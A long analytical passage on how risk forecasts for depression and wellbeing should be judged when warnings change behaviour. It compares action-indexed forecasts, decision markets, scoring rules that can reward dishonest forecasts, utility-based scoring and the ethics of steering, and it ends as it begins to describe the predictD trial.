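The charge of futility seems to me too strong given the facts in this exchange. When therapy places are scarce, deciding who goes first is a decision about treatment, and Krishnadas and colleagues themselves accept that risk scores can help with triage if nobody presents them as a guide to individual treatment.

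The charge of harm is harder to dismiss. Seyedsalehi and colleagues say that a forecast of risk under usual care holds only where treatment practices resemble those in the records, and a successful warning changes those practices. The clinic in the table went wrong in year 2 even though it was only doing triage. But Krishnadas and colleagues offer no case of a psychiatric patient whom such a model has harmed. Their main example, the pneumonia models, shows what a model can wrongly learn, not what happened to patients as a result. Psychiatry had also offered little opportunity for harm a few years earlier. *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, a review of the literature up to July 2019, identified 584 prediction studies and only one model that anyone had considered for implementation.

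A forecast of what happens if nothing is done would answer the objection about harm, because it keeps treated people from looking safe. But it depends on the untestable assumptions that worry one side. It also doesn't tell a doctor which treatment to choose, which is what the other side wants to know.

### What counts as nothing

The kidney patients with a 59–62% risk "without treatment" were on dialysis the whole time, so "without treatment" meant without a transplant, with everything else continuing as usual. The meaning of doing nothing is clear enough for one operation, but much less clear for a person's life over the next year. Sperrin and colleagues note that even for heart disease, forecasting the risk without treatment requires considering every relevant intervention, including exercise, diet and giving up smoking as well as statins.

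A student who ignores a warning may still talk to a friend, change courses or go home for the summer. Suppose half of the students who don't go to therapy confide in a friend and have a 50% risk, while the other half tell nobody and have a 70% risk. The risk "if you don't go to therapy" is then 60%, and the risk "if you don't tell anyone" is 70%. A forecaster could present either figure as the risk if nothing is done, and so could choose the more alarming one without saying anything false.

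It also matters whether one person goes without help or everybody does. Van Geloven and colleagues point out in their kidney paper that a forecast for a world without treatment fails if people would behave differently knowing that none was available. Students at a university with no counselling service, for example, might look after one another more. A student who hears a warning and does nothing may also fare differently from one who never heard it, because hearing it could be worrying or reassuring.

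In some situations, people almost always intervene. If doctors treat every patient with certain symptoms within a year, no records show what happens to such patients when they go untreated for longer. A forecaster can extrapolate from milder cases or shorten the period that the forecast covers. The lack of records is a serious limitation for severe depression, because doctors and families are most likely to step in when someone is in the greatest danger.

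A forecaster can remove much of the vagueness by naming the action she assumes won't be taken. "60% if you don't start therapy in the next three months and otherwise live as people in your position usually do" is clumsier than "60% if nothing changes", but two people who read it will picture the same situation. It also gives an auditor a definite condition to check in the records.

### A high risk and a useful treatment

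Even a well-defined no-action forecast leaves out which action would help, and most people want to know that next. Two women might each have a 60% risk of being unhappy in a year. One has been depressed since her teens and has never had treatment, and therapy would reduce her risk to 20%. The other is in debt and sleeping badly because of it. Therapy would reduce her risk only to 55%, but help with the debt would reduce it to 25%. Both women get the same warning. If both go to therapy, the second spends months on something that barely helps her, and she may conclude that nothing else will help either.

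A clinic that allocates places by no-action risk can make the same mistake on a larger scale. The intensive-care paper objects that models which ignore treatment assume that benefit rises steadily with risk, which isn't always true. If the clinic offers its 100 places to people like the second woman, about 5 fewer of them become unhappy. If it offers them to people whose risk is 40% but would fall to 10% with therapy, 30 fewer become unhappy. The no-action forecast gives the first group priority, and would do so even if all its numbers were correct.

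## The view that a forecast should cover each possible action

A forecaster can avoid this mistake by giving a separate number for each course of action. She would tell the first woman that her risk is 60% if she carries on as she is and 20% if she has therapy. She would tell the second that her risk is 60% if she carries on, 55% with therapy and 25% with help for her debts. Each woman can then see what is worth trying, and a clinic can offer its places to the people who would gain most from them.

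Such a set of numbers is an action-indexed forecast. The forecaster states the probability that yᵃ = 1 given x for every action a on her list, including doing nothing, where yᵃ is what would happen to a person who took action a. Boeken and colleagues mention a well-known example of a similar format. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change forecasts average global temperature separately for several scenarios of air pollution, so it doesn't have to guess how governments will react to its forecasts.

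The format would also expose some self-fulfilling forecasts. If the counselling service that turned away 100 students had seen "80% without a place, 60% with one", it would have known that a place lowered their risk.

Suppose the hundred people with the sharp threshold hear "60% if you carry on, 20% if you have therapy". The risk of carrying on is high enough to move them, so they all have therapy, and on average 20 become unhappy. An auditor compares the outcomes with the forecast for the action they took, which is 20%. The expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16, half that of the plain 60% warning, which led to the same good result. The forecaster also no longer gains by understating the 60% as 59%, because nobody would then have therapy and her expected error would rise to 0.24.

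But the auditor still can't tell a heeded warning from a wrong one. If the risk was 20% all along and therapy had no effect, the same forecast would lead to the same outcomes and the same expected error of 0.16. This scoring keeps a careful forecaster from losing her reputation because people listened to her, but it also gives a careless forecaster an excellent score without her having to claim that people heeded her warning.

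### When a correct forecast must exist

If everyone goes to therapy when the forecast is 60% and stays at home when it is 59%, no single number can come true. Giving a separate number for each action avoids this problem. Publishing the forecast still changes how many people go to therapy, but not how therapy affects those who go.

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant when, for any given action, the outcome's probability is the same whatever forecast people heard. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. The true probability for each action is then fixed, so exactly one forecast is correct.

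They apply this to their Covid-19 example, in which no single forecast could be right. A forecaster who says "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right about both. The policy makers choose distancing, and there are few cases, as forecast for that policy.

The two conditions are also necessary in one sense. Suppose a forecaster knows which things can influence which, but not how strongly or in what direction. Boeken and colleagues prove that she can be sure a correct forecast exists only if the conditions hold. If the conditions fail, they can always construct a case in which no forecast is correct. In a therapy version of their construction, people who hear "20% with therapy" become complacent, skip sessions and end up with a risk of 30%, while people who hear any other number work hard and end up with 20%, so no number for therapy is correct. Real complacency would probably change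 gradually with the forecast, and a fixed point would then exist for the reason that Simon and others gave in 1954, but the forecaster would have to find it.

A warning cannot defeat an action-indexed forecast by changing which action a person chooses, but it can still do so by affecting the outcome directly, such as by causing worry. If the warning affects the outcome by another route, the forecaster can sometimes add that route to her list of actions. For example, if a warning leads some students to confide in a friend as well as to seek therapy, she can give four numbers: for therapy, confiding, both and neither. Each further yes-or-no action doubles the count, so ten such actions would require 1,024 forecasts. Boeken and colleagues also assume that the actions are separate options, whereas a person can have any number of therapy sessions and put more or less effort into each. They concede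 that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

Covid forecasters in Germany and Poland limited the problem more simply, as Boeken and colleagues mention in passing, by forecasting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. A forecast of someone's distress next week would limit the problem in the same way, since therapy takes longer than that to work, but it would also come too late for therapy to prevent the distress.

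### Who goes to therapy, and what therapy does for them

The other condition, that nothing else affects both the action and the outcome, fails whenever people who feel worse are more likely to seek help. A forecaster can then give an accurate forecast for each action and still mislead people about the effect of seeking help.

Suppose that 200 people are at risk, half of them severe cases and half mild. Severe cases have a 90% risk of being unhappy in a year without therapy and a 50% risk with it. Mild cases have a 30% risk without therapy and a 10% risk with it. Therapy therefore helps everyone. Of the 100 people who go, 80 are severe cases, and of the 100 who don't, only 20 are. The shares who become unhappy are

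with therapy: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

without therapy: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

Therapy looks useless because the people who had it were much worse off to begin with. If 90 of the 100 people in therapy were severe cases and only 10 of the others were, the figures would be 46% with therapy and 36% without, and therapy would look harmful.

The pair "42% with therapy, 42% without" is a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of unhappiness among people who turn out to take each action, for whatever reason. An action-indexed forecast gives the chance that a particular person will be unhappy if she goes to therapy, and the chance if she doesn't. For a person whose severity the forecaster doesn't know, the correct action-indexed forecast is 30% with therapy and 60% without, because half of the 200 people are severe cases whichever action we imagine everyone taking. A trial that assigned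 therapy by lottery would find roughly these figures.

Ordinary scoring gives the misleading pair the better score. On the records of these 200 people, "42% and 42%" has an expected squared error of 0.244, compared with 0.267 for "30% and 60%". The first pair is also perfectly calibrated, while the second appears to understate the risk with therapy by 12 points and overstate the risk without it by 18.

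Publishing the conditional forecast also changes who goes to therapy, and therefore the rates it was supposed to predict. Suppose the forecaster announces a 42% risk of unhappiness with or without therapy. The 20 mild cases who would have gone see no point and stay home, but the 80 severe cases feel bad enough to go anyway. Everyone in therapy is now a severe case, and 50% of them become unhappy, compared with 40% of the people who stay away. When the forecaster updates her figures for a second group of 200 just like the first, therapy appears to raise the risk by ten points, so nobody goes.

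| What people hear | Who goes to therapy | Unhappy with therapy | Unhappy without | Total unhappy, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 severe, 20 mild | 42% | 42% | 84 |
| 42% with, 42% without | 80 severe | 50% | 40% | 88 |
| 50% with, 40% without | Nobody | – | 60% | 120 |
| 30% with, 60% without | Everyone | 30% | – | 60 |

After the third row, no one is in therapy, so no one's recovery there could correct the forecast. Twice as many people are unhappy as when everyone hears the action-indexed forecast, although an auditor of the original records would have given the conditional forecast the better score.

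A forecaster who can measure severity avoids this problem by giving severe cases "50% with therapy, 90% without" and mild cases "10% with therapy, 30% without". Within each group, nothing that affects the outcome also affects who goes to therapy, so the conditional and action-indexed forecasts are the same. Boeken and colleagues show that their results also hold for forecasts that use such background information. This works only if the forecaster has the right information, which the New Zealand heart model lacked. People decide whether to have therapy partly on things that no questionnaire covers, such as how bad last night was.

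### Markets that bet on a decision

The same confusion affects prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs and onlookers read the price as the event's probability. Some of these markets attach a condition to each contract. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits the economist Robin Hanson with the term "decision markets" for markets in which experts forecast what will happen if someone adopts a policy or makes a decision. Hanson has proposed a form of government called futarchy, which would use such markets to choose policies.

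Two markets could take bets on whether a particular student will be unhappy in a year. One counts only if she starts therapy and the other only if she doesn't, and traders in the market that doesn't count get their money back. If she is one of the 200 people and the traders can't tell whether she is a severe case, a contract that pays $1 if she becomes unhappy will trade at 42 cents in both markets. A trader who knows that therapy works can't make money by correcting the price. If he sells the therapy contract at 30 cents, he will lose 12 cents on average, because the bet stands only if the student starts therapy, and the students who do are mostly severe cases.

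*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the general objection that these prices show how likely an outcome is when an action is observed, while a decision maker needs to know how likely it is if she takes the action. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* compares the problem to epidemiology, where a common cause can make a harmless habit look dangerous. In its imaginary example, traders expect a nuclear attack on the United States to be more likely if Hillary Clinton becomes president, but only because both events depend on whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power in North Korea. According to a passage quoted in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Bolton Bailey ran another of these thought experiments for real, with one market on an ordinary coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one on a trick coin. The experiment reproduced the problem, although in a setup designed to produce it.

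Hanson accepts that the problem exists but thinks it is usually small. In *Decision Selection Bias* he describes a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Traders have only a rough idea of what the shares would be worth under each decision, but the board knows exactly. On the traders' information, the company should dismiss her. But the price for each decision reflects only the situations in which the board would make that decision, so keeping her looks better when the two prices are compared. Hanson says he chose this example as a worst case and that most other patterns of uncertainty cause no such reversal.

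He also notes that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision draws on information that the market prices lack. To prevent this, he would either let the prices determine the decision or have the decision makers trade in the market and reveal what they know. He would also announce the moment of decision clearly and overrule a few decisions at random.

His condition is reassuring for a company whose directors can trade on what they know, but much less so for wellbeing, because a person deciding whether to have therapy nearly always knows something about her own state that the forecaster doesn't. The nearest equivalent to letting her trade is to ask her in detail how she is before making the forecast. That helps, but some people will understate their troubles to a university or an employer.

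Basing the decision on the market's forecasts may not remove the problem either. Suppose a university will fund a new counselling programme if traders expect fewer unhappy students with it than without it. If the traders come to believe that the university would approve the programme under this rule only in a terrible year, they will expect many unhappy students if it goes ahead, even if they think it would help in any year. The university then rejects the programme, the contracts that depended on approval are refunded, and nobody learns whether the belief was right. Few organisations have made decisions this way, so how often real traders would form such a belief is an open question.

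### A lie that nobody tests

Even when a forecaster knows the correct forecast, her score may give her a reason to report a different one. Tuomas Sandholm and Abraham Othman described this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), which *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* calls the first explicit, formal treatment of someone who makes decisions based on expert forecasts.

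Suppose a lonely student has a 30% risk of becoming unhappy if she moves in with her sister and a 90% risk if she stays in her flat. She will choose whichever option has the lower forecast risk. If the forecaster reports both risks truthfully, she moves in with her sister, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster gives the true risk for staying but falsely says that moving carries a 95% risk, she stays in her flat, and the expected squared error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

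The forecaster's lie has cut her error by more than half. If she tells it to 100 such students, all of them stay in their flats and about 90 become unhappy, as she said they would. She is perfectly calibrated, but 60 more students are unhappy than if she had told the truth. The lie will never show up in her record, because nobody finds out what would have happened at the sisters' houses.

She has steered the students towards the most predictable outcome. If the risk is q, an honest forecaster's expected error is q(1 − q), so she gains by lying whenever the worse option has a risk further from 50% than the better one. Boeken and colleagues give a harmless-looking example with traffic. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there and send everybody down the more predictable Route B, so that her claim about Route A is never tested.

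The incentive depends on the numbers, and it affects the people in the earlier examples unevenly. The table assumes that each person chooses the option with the lower forecast and that the forecaster tells the truth about the option that person takes.

| Who hears the forecast | Risk without therapy | Risk with therapy | Expected error if she is honest and they go | Expected error if she talks them out of it |
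|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hundred people | 60% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Mild cases | 30% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Severe cases | 90% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

An honest forecaster scores better on the hundred people and the mild cases, but worse on the severe cases, because therapy takes their unhappiness from nearly certain to about a 50% chance, which is harder to predict. Therapy lowers their risk by 40 percentage points, twice as much as for the mild cases, yet a forecaster scored on accuracy would talk them out of it.

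The score alone can tempt a forecaster to lie, even if she has no stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* notes that Othman and Sandholm assumed experts with no direct interest in the decision. A forecaster who does have a stake has further reasons to lie. A clinic that charges for therapy could tell everyone that their risk without it is 95%, and as long as they all came, the figure would never be tested.

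Replacing squared error with another scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports that when the decision maker always picks the option that looks best, the market may fail to reward honest forecasts, whatever scoring rule it uses. The paper then considers decisions in which every option has some chance of being chosen.

Boeken and colleagues extend another of Othman and Sandholm's results, which helps to explain why. Suppose a person always takes the action with the best forecast, and we want a scoring rule under which telling the truth about every action earns the best expected score. Under such a rule, forecasts for the actions not taken can affect the score only through their effect on the choice. If the student would move in with her sister whether the forecast for the flat was 70%, 80% or 90%, the forecaster must get the same score for all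 three. The rule can avoid penalizing a true forecast for the flat, but it can't give that forecast a higher score than a false one that leads to the same choice.

### The impossibility theorem

The forecaster who lied about the sister's house was at least right about the flat. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee, for every way people might respond to forecasts, that a forecaster will be honest about even the action people actually take.

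An ordinary rule here is one that compares the number forecast for the action taken with what happened afterwards. The theorem assumes that the outcome is forecast-invariant, which favours the forecaster because it means a correct forecast exists. It covers two cases, one where the forecast completely determines which action people choose and one where every action has some chance of being chosen whatever the forecast. The rule must meet one requirement. For some pair of outcomes, one harder to predict than the other, a somewhat wrong forecast of the easier outcome must score worse than a correct forecast of it but better than a correct forecast of the harder one.

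Squared error meets this requirement. If the true risk is 50%, a correct forecast has an expected error of 0.25. If the true risk is 25%, the expected error is 0.1875 for a correct forecast and 0.1975 for a mistaken forecast of 15%. The mistaken forecast of the lower risk therefore has a smaller expected error than the correct forecast of the higher risk.

According to the theorem, for any such rule there is some way of choosing actions under which a forecaster gets her best expected score by giving a false forecast for the action taken. For example, a clinic might protect its success rate by admitting only people whose forecast risk with therapy is 15% or less. An applicant has a 50% risk without therapy and a 25% risk with it. If the forecaster reports both risks accurately, the clinic turns him away, and her expected error is 0.25. If she says his risk with therapy is 15%, the clinic admits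 him, and her expected error is 0.1975. Anyone with enough such cases could see that her forecast was false, because 25% of the people admitted would become unhappy rather than 15%, but she would still have the better score.

Making some of the clinic's decisions at random doesn't necessarily help. If it decides a third of applications by a coin toss and the rest by its usual rule, the honest forecaster's expected error is about 0.24, and the dishonest one's is about 0.21. Boeken and colleagues find the same pattern with the same two risks and a more contrived rule for choosing between them.

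The theorem is a worst-case result. For each ordinary scoring rule, some pattern of decisions lets a false forecast score better than an honest one, though under many patterns honesty still scores best, as it did with the hundred people. But a forecaster who warns thousands of people and institutions will meet many patterns of decisions, and clinics do select patients who seem likely to do well. Squared error scored both the applicant's and the lonely student's false forecasts better than honest ones, although his got him therapy that halved his risk and hers left her much worse off.

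Several approaches avoid the proof's conclusion. Boeken and colleagues show that honesty can earn the best score if people always choose the action that the forecast makes look best and the forecaster receives a utility score, equal to the value of the resulting outcome. They also propose estimating the gap between the forecast and the true probability and scoring only that gap, and they mention work by Hudson in which several forecasters compete.

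## The view that a warning should be judged by the wellbeing it produces

On the fourth view, a warning is good if people's lives go better because of it, whether or not it comes true. The forecaster who lied to talk the lonely student out of moving in with her sister more than halved her squared error, but she also cut the student's chance of staying well from 70% to 10%. If her pay had depended on how the student's year went, the lie would have lowered her expected pay.

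The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a moral argument for this view in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be very unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out less badly, and that having been wrong may be to their credit. Jonas was writing about technology's threat to the future of humanity, but the argument also applies to a family doctor who warns a patient. If the patient starts therapy and stays well, the doctor has achieved her aim, and a score that counts this against her measures the wrong thing.

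The meteorologist Allan Murphy drew a related distinction in his 1993 essay *What Is a Good Forecast?* A forecast's quality is how closely it matches the weather that follows. Its value is the benefit people get from using it to make decisions, so a forecast that influences no decision has none. Higher-quality weather forecasts are usually more valuable too. Covering a crop doesn't change the temperature, so a farmer with a more accurate frost forecast can better judge when to cover it. For the hundred people with the sharp threshold, however, the 59% forecast is more accurate but the 60% forecast is more useful.

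The farmer's situation also makes value easy to measure, because the next morning anyone can work out what covering the crop would have been worth, even if he left it bare. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score of this kind, which compares a recommendation with the outcome whether or not anyone followed it. Honest advice scores highest if it doesn't affect the recorded outcome. That condition fails when people follow the advice and only the results of their choice are ever observed, as with therapy.

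### Models that succeed by changing events

Philosophers of science took up the question during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) discuss a model that researchers at Imperial College London published in March 2020. It projected that demand for critical care beds would far exceed British hospitals' capacity. The government changed its strategy immediately and adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days. When policies like these work, the epidemic turns out milder than the projection for a country that did less. Critics then call the model too pessimistic, although a milder epidemic is what the Imperial modellers were hoping for. Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that a model can succeed by changing the course of an epidemic as well as by predicting it.

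*Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann 2025) quotes a passage that compares the modellers to a doctor who warns a patient about his unhealthy lifestyle. Nobody thinks the doctor incompetent for being unable to say whether he would have had a heart attack without the warning.

A later paper, *Austinian model evaluation* (van Basshuysen, 2023), borrows an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who says "I apologise" isn't describing anything, so we ask whether the apology worked, not whether it was true. Van Basshuysen thinks we can judge some models in the same way, such as economists' designs for auctions and for matching organ donors with patients. He adds that a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it worked. For example, modellers might advise a government to pay people to get vaccinated and correctly predict the uptake, but the model achieves nothing if those people would have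 got vaccinated anyway to protect their families.

This example is also a problem for the fourth view. A count of people who stayed well can't show that a warning kept them well, any more than an accurate forecast can. An auditor would still need to know how many people would have become unhappy without the warning.

### Paying the forecaster a share of the outcome

The utility score pays the forecaster U, the value of what happens to a person, say 1 if they stay well and 0 if they become unhappy. This can give her good reasons to act well without anyone knowing what U would have been if she had kept quiet. She can't change that value, so subtracting it from her pay would lower the pay without changing which forecast earns her the most.

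| Published forecast | Do people act? | Expected squared error | Expected utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Yes | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 59% | No | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 20% | No | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The forecaster now gets twice as much credit for the warning that helps as for the one that doesn't. Perdomo notes that the theory of performative prediction already allows for this. A developer can replace squared error with a measure that depends only on how things turn out, which makes the optimal forecast the one that leads to the best outcomes.

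With action-indexed forecasts, the utility score also gives the forecaster no reason to lie, under certain conditions. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) imagine a firm that hires an expert to advise on a major decision and then follows his recommendation. The simplest way to get honest advice is to give him a fixed share of the firm, because he then wants whatever makes the firm worth most. Boeken and colleagues apply this result to forecasts that cover every action.

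The utility score is proper if a person always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast, judges "best" by the same U that determines the forecaster's score, and faces a risk under each action that doesn't depend on which forecast people heard. A truthful forecast then leads the person to the action that is best as far as the forecaster knows. A false forecast can only lead to that action or a worse one, so the forecaster can't expect a higher score from it.

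Scoring by wellbeing removes the temptations that squared error created. The forecaster expects a score of 0.7 if she sends the lonely student to her sister and 0.1 if she keeps her in her flat. For the severe cases, whose risk falls from 90% to 50% with therapy, the forecaster expects 0.5 if they go and 0.1 if she talks them out of it.

Honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the forecaster's best strategy when decisions follow a different rule. Suppose the clinic admits only people whose forecast risk with therapy is 15% or less, and the applicant's true risk with therapy is 25%. If the forecaster reports 25%, the clinic turns him away and her expected score is 0.5. If she reports 15%, he gets in and her expected score is 0.75. Their interests still coincide, but both do better if she lies.

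### Why 99% pays as well as 60%

The first objection to the utility score is that it doesn't penalize exaggeration. As the table shows, the forecaster gets the same score for telling the hundred people 99% as for telling them 60%. Giving a separate number for each action doesn't fix this. "60% without therapy and 20% with it", "99% and 20%" and "99% and 98%" all send everyone to therapy, so they all score 0.8. The score depends only on which action looks best, so a forecaster who knows that therapy helps, but not how much, does as well as one who knows the exact figures.

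Exaggeration sometimes scores better than honesty. Among the hundred people who respond gradually, a forecast of 60% leaves 36 unhappy and a forecast of 100% would leave 20, so a forecaster would score highest by telling everyone that they are certain to be unhappy.

This is a serious fault in advice to individuals. A woman who hears "99% and 98%" learns that therapy is the better choice, but she might reasonably decide that a one-point improvement isn't worth the evenings and the fees. If she hears "99% and 20%", she may spend far more time and money on therapy than it is worth to her. Van Basshuysen is sympathetic to judging models by their effects, but he rules out exaggeration. A modeller who overstated the risk of a disease to get more people vaccinated would be imposing her values on the public without democratic authority, even if people were better off as a result.

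Paying for accuracy as well is the obvious remedy, but it can again tempt the expert to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment must favour the action the expert thinks best, whatever his beliefs, then the action's expected utility is the only thing about its outcome that the payment can also strictly reward him for reporting honestly. One way to do this is to sell him shares in the outcome at a rising price. He buys until the next share costs more than he thinks it is worth, which reveals the utility he expects.

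For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest rule of this kind is easy to state. The forecaster recommends an action, gives the chance m that the person will stay well, and receives

m × U − m²/2.

If she sends the hundred people to therapy and correctly says that 80% will stay well, her expected score is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. If she sends them but says 99%, it is about 0.30. If she advises against therapy and correctly says that 40% will stay well, it is 0.08. Since U is either 0 or 1, the formula equals half of U minus half of the squared error, so giving wellbeing and accuracy equal weight does no harm here.

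This helps less when the outcome has many levels. If U depends on a person's K10 total, the rule can get the forecaster to report the expected average total honestly, but not the chance that the total will pass some cut-off. Two groups can have the same average distress even though far more people in one are in serious trouble.

### Adding a small score for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues get round this limit by assuming that whoever designs the payment knows something about how much is at stake. The forecaster receives the utility score plus a small accuracy score for the action that the person takes. With squared error, the rule is

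U + w × (1 − (p − y)²),

where p is the forecast risk for that action and y is 1 if the person becomes unhappy. U and the accuracy score both run from 0 to 1. The weight w must be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions.

For the hundred people, expected utility is 0.8 with therapy and 0.4 without it, a gap of 0.4. Suppose we choose a weight of 0.3 and each person takes the action with the lower forecast risk.

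| Forecast without therapy | Forecast with therapy | Do people go? | Expected utility score | Accuracy part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| 99% | 20% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| 99% | 50% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.225 | 1.025 |
| 99% | 98% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.069 | 0.869 |
| 60% | 95% | No | 0.4 | 0.228 | 0.628 |

The accuracy part adds at most 0.3 to the score. A forecaster who talks people out of therapy can therefore score at most 0.7, even if she predicts their unhappiness perfectly, while one who sends them to therapy scores at least 0.8. She can raise that score further only by correctly stating their risk with therapy. The rule also protects people with severe cases, because the forecaster's expected score is 0.725 if she tells them the truth and 0.373 if she keeps them out of therapy, although their unhappiness without it is much easier to predict.

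The first two rows show that a forecaster can put the risk without therapy at 99% and lose nothing, because nobody tests that number. The rule therefore corrects only the reassuring part of the warning, the risk with therapy, and leaves unchecked the number that frightens people into acting. A better formula wouldn't help, because nobody observes what would have happened without therapy, just as no proper rule could reward the truth about the lonely student's flat once she had moved out.

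The designer must also know the size of the gap before hearing the forecast. If therapy would cut some people's risk only from 30% to 25%, the gap is 0.05 and the weight must be smaller still. At a weight of 0.04, a forecaster would lose 0.0025 per person for telling these people that their risk was 50% with therapy and higher without it. In theory that is still an incentive to be honest, but few forecasters would work hard to avoid so small a loss. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a gap is easier to assume for a "high-risk, high-reward" choice, such as whether to have a dangerous operation.

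### What false alarms cost

A warning can do harm even when every number in it is correct. Suppose 100 people each have a 6% risk of becoming unhappy, and therapy would cut it to 2%. If U counts only whether they are well at the end of the year, the forecaster earns more by sending all of them to therapy, since 4 fewer become unhappy. But suppose the time, money and worry of therapy are as bad for a person as a 10-percentage-point rise in that risk. The warnings then do as much harm as making 10 people unhappy, while preventing only 4 from becoming unhappy.

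The designer can solve this by subtracting the cost of therapy from U, unless the forecaster gains from the decision in some other way. Suppose the forecaster is a private clinic that receives $500 for each person who stays well, loses $50 for each course of therapy to reflect its cost to the patient, and makes $100 profit on each course. Sending one of these low-risk people to therapy earns the clinic $20 for the reduced risk and $100 in profit, so it still gains $70 after losing the $50. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* models this situation by giving the expert her own utility for each decision, which the payment has to offset.

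Scarce places create another problem. Suppose the two groups that competed for a clinic's 100 places in the retraining example, with risks of 60% and 30%, each have their own forecaster. If both forecasters are honest, the first group gets the places and 50 people become unhappy. But the second forecaster is paid only for her own group, so she claims that their risk without therapy is 99%. Her group then gets the places and 20 more of its members stay well, but the total number of unhappy people rises to 70. The combined rule doesn't deter her, because she can still be honest about their risk with therapy.

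Exaggeration also makes people less likely to believe the next warning. If half of the next hundred people ignore a correct forecast because last year's was absurd, 40 of the hundred become unhappy instead of 20. A forecaster whose pay depends on results over many years would take this into account, but one who expects to leave, or who shares her reputation with other forecasters, has less reason to. Ortmann makes the same point about epidemiology, where people may stop trusting scientists whose models keep overestimating infections.

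Even honest warnings can lose people's trust by working. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that controversy over the Imperial College projections may have contributed to the British government's reluctance to impose a short lockdown in autumn 2020, as its scientific advisers were urging with growing urgency, though many other things weighed on that decision. Jonas thought that when the survival of humanity is at stake, we should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. His argument is much less persuasive for warnings about unhappiness, because a student who has ignored one false alarm may need to believe a true one the following year.

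### Who decides what counts as better

The objection to steering is more fundamental. According to Ortmann, the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argued in 2022 that influencing people is "never a legitimate purpose for a model". Measures such as social distancing have drawbacks as well as benefits, and reasonable people disagree about whether they are worth it. A scientist who builds a model to bring about the result she prefers decides that question for everyone else while appearing only to inform them.

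Van Basshuysen replies that an honest model leaves people free to weigh the pros and cons for themselves, even if its maker hopes they will act on it. The 2021 paper is stricter, and allows people to consider a model's effects when they look back at how good it was, but not scientists to choose or build a model for the sake of those effects. The paper calls that "wishful modelling". Ortmann doubts that this distinction can be maintained, and points out that the doctor in the paper's own example warns her patient because she wants him to change.

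A utility score pays a forecaster according to how people's lives turn out, which gives her reason to choose forecasts for their effects rather than their accuracy. Whether this harms people depends largely on whose values determine U. Suppose that a student has a 40% risk of becoming unhappy if she finishes a demanding degree and a 25% risk if she drops out. She would accept the extra risk because the degree matters to her. The university pays its forecaster 1 if the student ends up well and 0 otherwise, so the forecaster's expected payment is 0.6 if the student finishes and 0.75 if she drops out. If the forecaster claims that finishing carries an 80% risk, the student may be persuaded to give up the degree.

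The combined rule doesn't prevent this either. The forecaster tells the truth about dropping out, and the student drops out, so nobody tests the claim about staying. Ortmann lists several wrongs in such cases, including that the forecaster hides what she is doing and makes a decision that belongs to someone else. He still thinks that steering is sometimes unavoidable, and that whoever does it must be able to justify the choice.

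The danger grows with the forecaster's influence. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that we should worry less about forecasts that change events than about a few sources having more influence than their evidence justifies. A student who hears different risks from her doctor and her university has some reason to question both. If one model advises every student on campus, its errors and the idea of a good life built into it affect all of them.

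### Improving the answers instead of the lives

The forecaster's pay also depends on someone measuring people's wellbeing, usually with a questionnaire. Suppose U is 1 for anyone who scores below 10 on the PHQ-9 and 0 for everyone else, and a counselling service has one place left. With help, one student's score would fall from 11 to 9, and another's from 22 to 12. The second student would improve five times as much, but only the first would count as a success, so a forecaster paid according to U has reason to direct the place to the first student. Basing U on the whole score instead of a cut-off would avoid this.

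It wouldn't stop people from influencing the answers. A university could send its follow-up questionnaire after exams instead of before, or counsellors could encourage students to answer more positively. The warning itself might also change how people describe their feelings. In each case the forecaster would earn more although nobody's life had improved, and the accuracy score wouldn't reveal this because it relies on the same answers. An interview with a clinician who hasn't seen the forecast would be harder to influence, but it costs far more than a questionnaire and can only establish whether someone is depressed, not whether she is satisfied with her life.

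## Do warnings of depression change what happens?

The four views disagree only if people respond to a warning and the response works. If a warning changes nothing, the risk after people hear it is the same as if nobody had responded. Under the first two views, a forecaster should then state the same number, and squared error rewards stating it. The examples so far have mostly assumed that people heed warnings and that therapy cuts a 60% risk to 20%. A large Spanish trial of a real depression warning found a much smaller effect.

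### The predictD trial

The predictD trial ran in 70 health centres in seven cities from October 2010 to July 2012. Bellón, Conejo-Cerón and colleagues (2013, *Preventing the onset of major depression*) planned to randomise whole centres instead of individual patients because doctors in the same centre work as a team, and those giving warnings might influence others who weren't.

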